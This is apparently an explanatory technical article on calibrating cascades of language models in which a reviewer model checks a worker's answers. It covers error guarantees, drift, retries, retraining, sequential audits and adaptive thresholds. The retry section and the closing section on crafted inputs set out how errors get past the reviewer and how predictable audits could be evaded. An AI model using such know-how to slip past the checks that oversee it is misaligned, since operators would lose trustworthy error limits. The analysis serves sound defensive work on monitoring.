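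| Method | Error it limits | Type of guarantee | What counts as the truth | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Disagreement among the pairs judged | High probability | Majority of human annotators | 500 pairs in the main test |
| Dou and colleagues | Accepted errors, as a share of all queries, up to *K* times the limit for one stage | On average | Answer key | At least 200 recommended per stage |
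| Sun and colleagues | Accepted errors, as a share of all queries, for each stage and in total | On average, including cases where the cascade fails its checks | Answer key | 2,275 per benchmark, plus 1,500 for a baseline |
| Kiyani and colleagues | Miss rate and false-rejection rate | High probability, plus an allowance | Expensive check | None beforehand, but continuing expensive checks |

None of the four puts a limit on the error rate of the answers a cascade delivers when its fallback model can be wrong. An operator who needs that limit can use Learn then Test with labels for both models' answers.

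They also don't limit the chance of error on any single query. With a 2% limit, the worker and reviewer may still be almost certain to fail on one question and to succeed on another. Dou and colleagues note that a guarantee for each query is impossible without further assumptions.

An overall error limit doesn't protect subgroups either. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 queries are about tax. A cascade could accept 20 wrong answers, all to tax queries, and still meet the 2% limit. The accepted-error rate would be 20% for tax queries and zero for the rest. Errors could well cluster this way if the worker and reviewer are wrong about tax law in the same way.

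An operator who can identify tax queries in advance can use labelled ones to set a separate threshold for them. A 2% limit on average requires at least 49 labelled queries. With 49, the threshold can't accept any wrong answers among them, because (0 + 1)/50 is already 2%. With 99, it can accept one. Other subgroups would need their own labels, so an operator can't protect a group they haven't identified.

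## What makes a measured error rate go out of date?

A threshold calibrated in September can be relied on to limit errors in November only if the queries, the models and the way the cascade uses them are still the same. Some changes are easy to miss because they barely show up in the cascade's own records.

### New kinds of query

Suppose the company in the running example launches a product, and a quarter of its queries are now about that product. The worker gets half of these wrong. The reviewer accepts 60% of those errors and rejects 20% of the right answers. On all other queries, the error rates stay the same.

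| Per 1,000 queries | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 220 | 240 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 120 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 7.7% | 15.8% |

The number of accepted errors doubles, but the escalation rate rises by only two points, which could pass for an ordinary fluctuation.

If the operator has measured each kind of query separately, they only need to reweight those error rates when the mix changes. The accepted-error rate is 6% for the old queries and 30% for the new ones, so if the new product's share grew to 40%, the overall rate would be 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 30% = 15.6%. A program can count topics without labels, but measuring the 30% rate requires labelled answers about the new product, which nobody has on launch day.

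A reviewer chosen by testing on one kind of query can also be the wrong choice for another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared ways of picking one answer from several that a model had written. Choosing by a combined score from many reviewers gave a right answer on 86–93% of maths questions, compared with about 81% for language-model judges. On graduate-level science questions, the combined score gave a right answer about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call. Taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of one added as much as 4.8 points on the science questions and almost nothing on the maths.

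### New versions of a model

OpenAI released successors to both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol within three months, so an operator may have to measure a cascade several times a year. How much work that takes depends on which model changes:

| New version of | Rates to measure again | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | All of them | New labels for the new answers, unless an answer key exists |
| Reviewer | *m*, *f* and the fallback model's error rate on rejected queries | None for *m* and *f*, because the new reviewer can judge old labelled answers |
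| Fallback model | Its error rate on rejected queries | New labels for its answers |

A new worker can change the miss rate even if the reviewer stays the same. Iyengar measured this on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, using the original tests as the reviewer and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were wrong. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

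A stronger worker can improve a cascade even if the tests accept a larger share of its errors. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found on the same tasks that accepted programs were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Iyengar presents the newer result as a replication, but it measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, while the earlier one measures the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak worker is wrong on 800 of 1,000 tasks and the tests accept 5% of its errors. They accept 40 wrong programs and all 200 right ones, so about 17% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a stronger worker is wrong on only 100 tasks and the tests accept 30% of its errors, about 3% of the accepted programs are wrong.

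When the reviewer gives scores, resetting the threshold may be enough to handle a change of worker. Iyengar tested 19 trained scorers on maths answers by a small and a large Llama 3.1 model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the scorers passed the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. After the threshold was reset so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, only nine did, about as many as chance would give. Resetting the threshold requires labelled answers from the new worker, and it isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests, which have no threshold.

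A company that hosts a model may also change it without renaming it. An operator can watch for this by keeping a few hundred old answers and sending them to the reviewer every week. Some verdicts will differ even if the model is the same, so the operator first has to measure how many normally do. This check needs no labels, but it can only show that the reviewer has changed, not whether it now misses more errors.

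### Retrying until the reviewer accepts

When the reviewer rejects an answer, an operator may ask the worker to try again before paying for the fallback model. Take a single question on which the worker is wrong with probability *q*, and suppose the tries are independent. Each try ends in an accepted wrong answer with probability *qm*, in an accepted right answer with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*), and otherwise in a rejection, with probability *R*. A second try happens only after one rejection, a third only after two, and so on. After up to *N* tries:

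chance of accepting a wrong answer = *qm* × (1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*^(*N* − 1))

chance of accepting a right answer = (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) × (1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*^(*N* − 1))

The long bracket is the same in both lines, so it cancels:

error rate among accepted answers = *qm* / [*qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)]

This result does not depend on the number of tries. If every query were like this one, 7.7% of accepted answers in the running example would be wrong after one try or after a hundred. The accepted-error rate would still rise with more tries, from 6% of all queries towards 7.7%, because the cascade would eventually accept an answer to nearly every query.

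Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes retries worse. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 queries are easy and 200 are hard. The worker has a 5% chance of being wrong on each easy query and an 80% chance on each hard one, while the reviewer has the same *m* and *f* on both. The first try then gives the same numbers as the running example.

| Tries allowed | Accepted answers | Wrong among them | Error rate among accepted answers |
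|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 60 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 919 | 89 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 959 | 106 | 11.0% |
| 5 | 987 | 121 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 999 | 128 | 12.8% |

The worker soon gets acceptable answers to the easy queries, so the later tries go mostly to hard ones. Of the answers accepted on the third try, 41% are wrong. Allowing three tries lowers the cost from 3.7 to about 2.4 units per query. But even if the fallback model made no mistakes, the delivered error rate would be 10.6%, higher than the original cascade's 10.3%.

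The effect is strongest on questions the worker can't answer. Llama 3 8B solved the average problem in Iyengar's maths set 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, at least one of ten tries would have been right on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. On such problems, retrying only gives the reviewer more wrong answers to accept. A reviewer that misses 30% of wrong answers would accept one within ten independent tries 97% of the time.

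Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern with real programs. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model and submitted the first one that passed the original tests. The share of submitted programs that were wrong rose with the number of tries, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for the Code Llama models. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit on tries was five or fewer for all four models shown, even if computing were free. The best limit may well be lower in a cascade, because a cascade can still send a task with no accepted program to the fallback model, while their experiment gave such a task a value of zero.

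Extra tries at an answer add accepted errors, whereas extra reviews of the same answer can't if all of them must accept it. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes retrying from repeated review.

The threshold also has to suit the number of attempts. In Iyengar's test on software repairs, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of problems fixed from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had a single attempt, because it discarded good repairs with nothing to replace them. Iyengar's planning method selected no review for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. An operator who adds retries should therefore calibrate and audit the final answers from the whole procedure, including retries.

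### Retraining the worker on rejected answers

Each escalation produces a stronger model's answer to a query the worker probably got wrong. Training the worker on these corrections could make escalations less frequent.

Rajput and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the reviewer. In each round they retrained the worker from its original state on all the corrections collected so far. The reviewer's estimate of the delivered error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The same cascade without retraining stayed near 13%. This was one training run and another might differ, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

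The worker got worse when it was trained on the corrections. The researchers tried two sizes of worker and three models as the source of corrections, including one from the worker's own family, and never saw an improvement. With repeated training, the worker's error rate eventually reached 100% as its output format broke down. They attribute the decline to training on only the hardest examples, written in another model's style. Their grader required an exact match, so some of the "errors" the reviewer accepted may have been correct answers in a broken format. A different training method might have worked.

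Even successful retraining may hit a limit. The corrections cover only errors the reviewer caught, so training doesn't directly target the errors the reviewer missed. In the running example, the worker starts with 140 caught errors and 60 missed ones per 1,000 queries. If training removed all 140 and left the 60 alone, the worker's error rate would fall from 20% to 6% and the escalation rate from 22% to 9.4%. But the reviewer would now accept every remaining error, so its miss rate would be 100% instead of the 30% the operator measured, and further rounds of retraining would have no caught errors to use.

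Rajput and colleagues call this limit the error floor. If *q*₀ and *m*₀ are the starting rates, and removing one caught error also removes *g* missed errors because the worker has improved in general, then:

error floor = *q*₀*m*₀ − *g* × *q*₀(1 − *m*₀)

With *g* = 0, the floor is the starting accepted-error rate. With *g* = 0.2, the running example's floor would be 6% − 0.2 × 14% = 3.2%. The formula leaves out the fallback model's own mistakes.

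Rajput and colleagues have shown the floor only in a synthetic model, where a small statistical classifier acts as the worker and the reviewer accepts everything in one region of the inputs. In that model, *q*₀*m*₀ was 33% and the delivered error rate levelled off at 25%, so *g* was about 0.8. When the worker also trained on its own accepted answers, including the mistakes, the final rate was 30%. As they acknowledge, a floor follows almost automatically from how they built the model, so it isn't evidence of how large the effect would be in a real cascade. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a related danger when accepted answers become training data. Sampling many answers per question lets in more answers to questions the worker almost never gets right, and those answers are the most likely to be wrong.

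They also tested two remedies in the same model. Using four reviewers, any of which could reject an answer, lowered the floor from 25% to 14%. Auditing a random 40% of items and training on the results lowered it only to 22%, since most of the checks went to items the reviewer already judged well. The first result may not carry over to real language models, which are unlikely to have independent blind regions as these four reviewers did. At 40 units per human check, auditing 40% of queries would cost 16 units per query, more than using the fallback model for everything.

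### Reusing advice without retraining

Wu and colleagues' system, Inter-Cascade, avoids retraining. When the stronger model answers an escalated query, it also writes a general strategy for problems of that kind, which the system stores. When a similar query arrives, the system adds the two closest-matching strategies to the worker's prompt. The worker's weights never change, so an operator can undo the effect of a bad strategy by deleting it.

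The benefit depends on how similar the queries are. On GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of the same maths problems, calls to the stronger model fell from 59% of queries to 31%, and accuracy on the questions the cascade answered rose from 66.0% to 70.4%. On questions about NASA's history, which have no such variants, calls fell only from 27% to 23% and accuracy rose by less than a point. The worker was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date.

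As Inter-Cascade's store of strategies grows, the worker's prompts change, and so does its behaviour, but the acceptance threshold was calibrated while the store was empty. Wu and colleagues prove that the error limit improves if more answers pass the threshold and fewer of them are wrong, but they assume these conditions rather than guarantee them. Their figures imply that on the NASA questions, wrong answers accepted from the worker rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.1% of all queries, while the cascade looked better because it escalated fewer queries. Some stored strategies may also be wrong, since the only filter is the stronger model's own confidence.

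### Checking again and again

An operator has to keep checking answers to notice any of these changes. Each fixed-size audit has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, so an operator who repeats it every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the audits are independent.

A confidence sequence allows any number of looks. Suppose the operator wants to show that at most 1% of accepted answers are wrong. A score starts at 1. Whenever a random check finds a right answer, the operator multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. Whenever it finds an error, the operator multiplies by 0.2. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the average multiplier would be:

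0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1

At any higher error rate, the average multiplier is below 1. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. So the operator can look at the score after every check, stop when it reaches 20, and claim the 1% limit with 95% confidence. Reaching 20 takes 373 checks with no errors, 574 with one, or 775 with two. An audit whose size is fixed in advance needs only 299 checks with no errors, or 473 with one.

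The confidence sequence is the range of error rates that remain after running such a test for every possible rate and discarding each one whose score reaches 20. If the true rate stays constant, there is a 95% probability that the range contains it at every look.

A similar score can raise an alarm when the error rate goes up. To detect a rise above 8%, the operator doubles the score at each error and multiplies it by 0.84/0.92 at each right answer. Over a long period with few errors, the score would fall so close to zero that it would take too long to recover, so the operator resets it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With resets, a false alarm will eventually occur, but setting the alarm at 1,000 instead of 20 keeps false alarms at least 1,000 checks apart on average.

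After the product launch described earlier, this alarm would take around 200 checks to go off. If the operator checks 1% of accepted answers, the cascade will have accepted about 20,000 answers by then, about 3,200 of them wrong. Checking a larger share of answers shortens the delay. Each check needs a randomly chosen accepted answer and a label for it from outside the cascade.

### Thresholds that adapt

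After an alarm, the operator has to recalibrate. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the acceptance threshold automatically. In a simple version for a 2% limit on accepted errors, the threshold rises by 0.049 after each accepted error and falls by 0.001 after every other query. The rises and falls balance when 2% of queries produce an accepted error.

The limit holds for any sequence of queries. Scores run from 0 to 1, so once the threshold passes 1, the cascade accepts nothing and makes no more accepted errors. The threshold can therefore never climb above about 1.05. If *E* is the number of accepted errors in *T* queries and the threshold started at 0 or higher:

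0.049*E* − 0.001(*T* − *E*) ≤ 1.05

This rearranges to *E* ≤ 0.02*T* + 21. After 1,000 queries, the accepted-error rate is at most 4.1%, and after 10,000 it is at most 2.2%.

This limit applies to the running average, so errors can still come in bursts. During an easy month, the threshold may fall so low that the cascade accepts nearly everything. When harder queries arrive, it will then accept many errors before the threshold rises again.

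The method also requires finding out whether each accepted answer was right. At the running example's acceptance rate, human checks at 40 units each would cost about 31 units per query, three times the price of the fallback model. The method therefore makes sense only where the correct answer becomes known without a human check, as with forecasts or predictions of whether a customer's payment will fail. The method by Kiyani and colleagues in the previous section needs fewer checks but gives a looser limit.

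### Inputs chosen to cause errors

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, showed that deliberately crafted inputs can lower a cascade's accuracy and raise its cost.

Calibration doesn't protect against inputs chosen to make the cascade fail. The 2% limit in the previous section relied on exchangeability, which holds for random draws from the same stream of queries. Somebody who looks for a query on which the cascade fails isn't drawing at random. Once they find one, they can send it a thousand times and may get a wrong answer every time. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the cascade fails on ordinary queries.

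Random audits have a similar weakness. If 50 of 100,000 accepted answers are errors that somebody deliberately provoked, an audit of 299 answers has a 14% chance of including any of them. Those 50 hardly affect the average error rate, but they may do more harm than all the other errors.

An adaptive threshold's limit on the running average error rate holds even when an attacker chooses the queries. But a run of provoked errors raises the threshold for everyone, so ordinary users' correct answers go to the fallback model at the operator's expense. With Kiyani and colleagues' method, the random checks must also be unpredictable. If an attacker could tell which answers the system would check, they could provoke errors only in the unchecked answers, and the threshold would never react.
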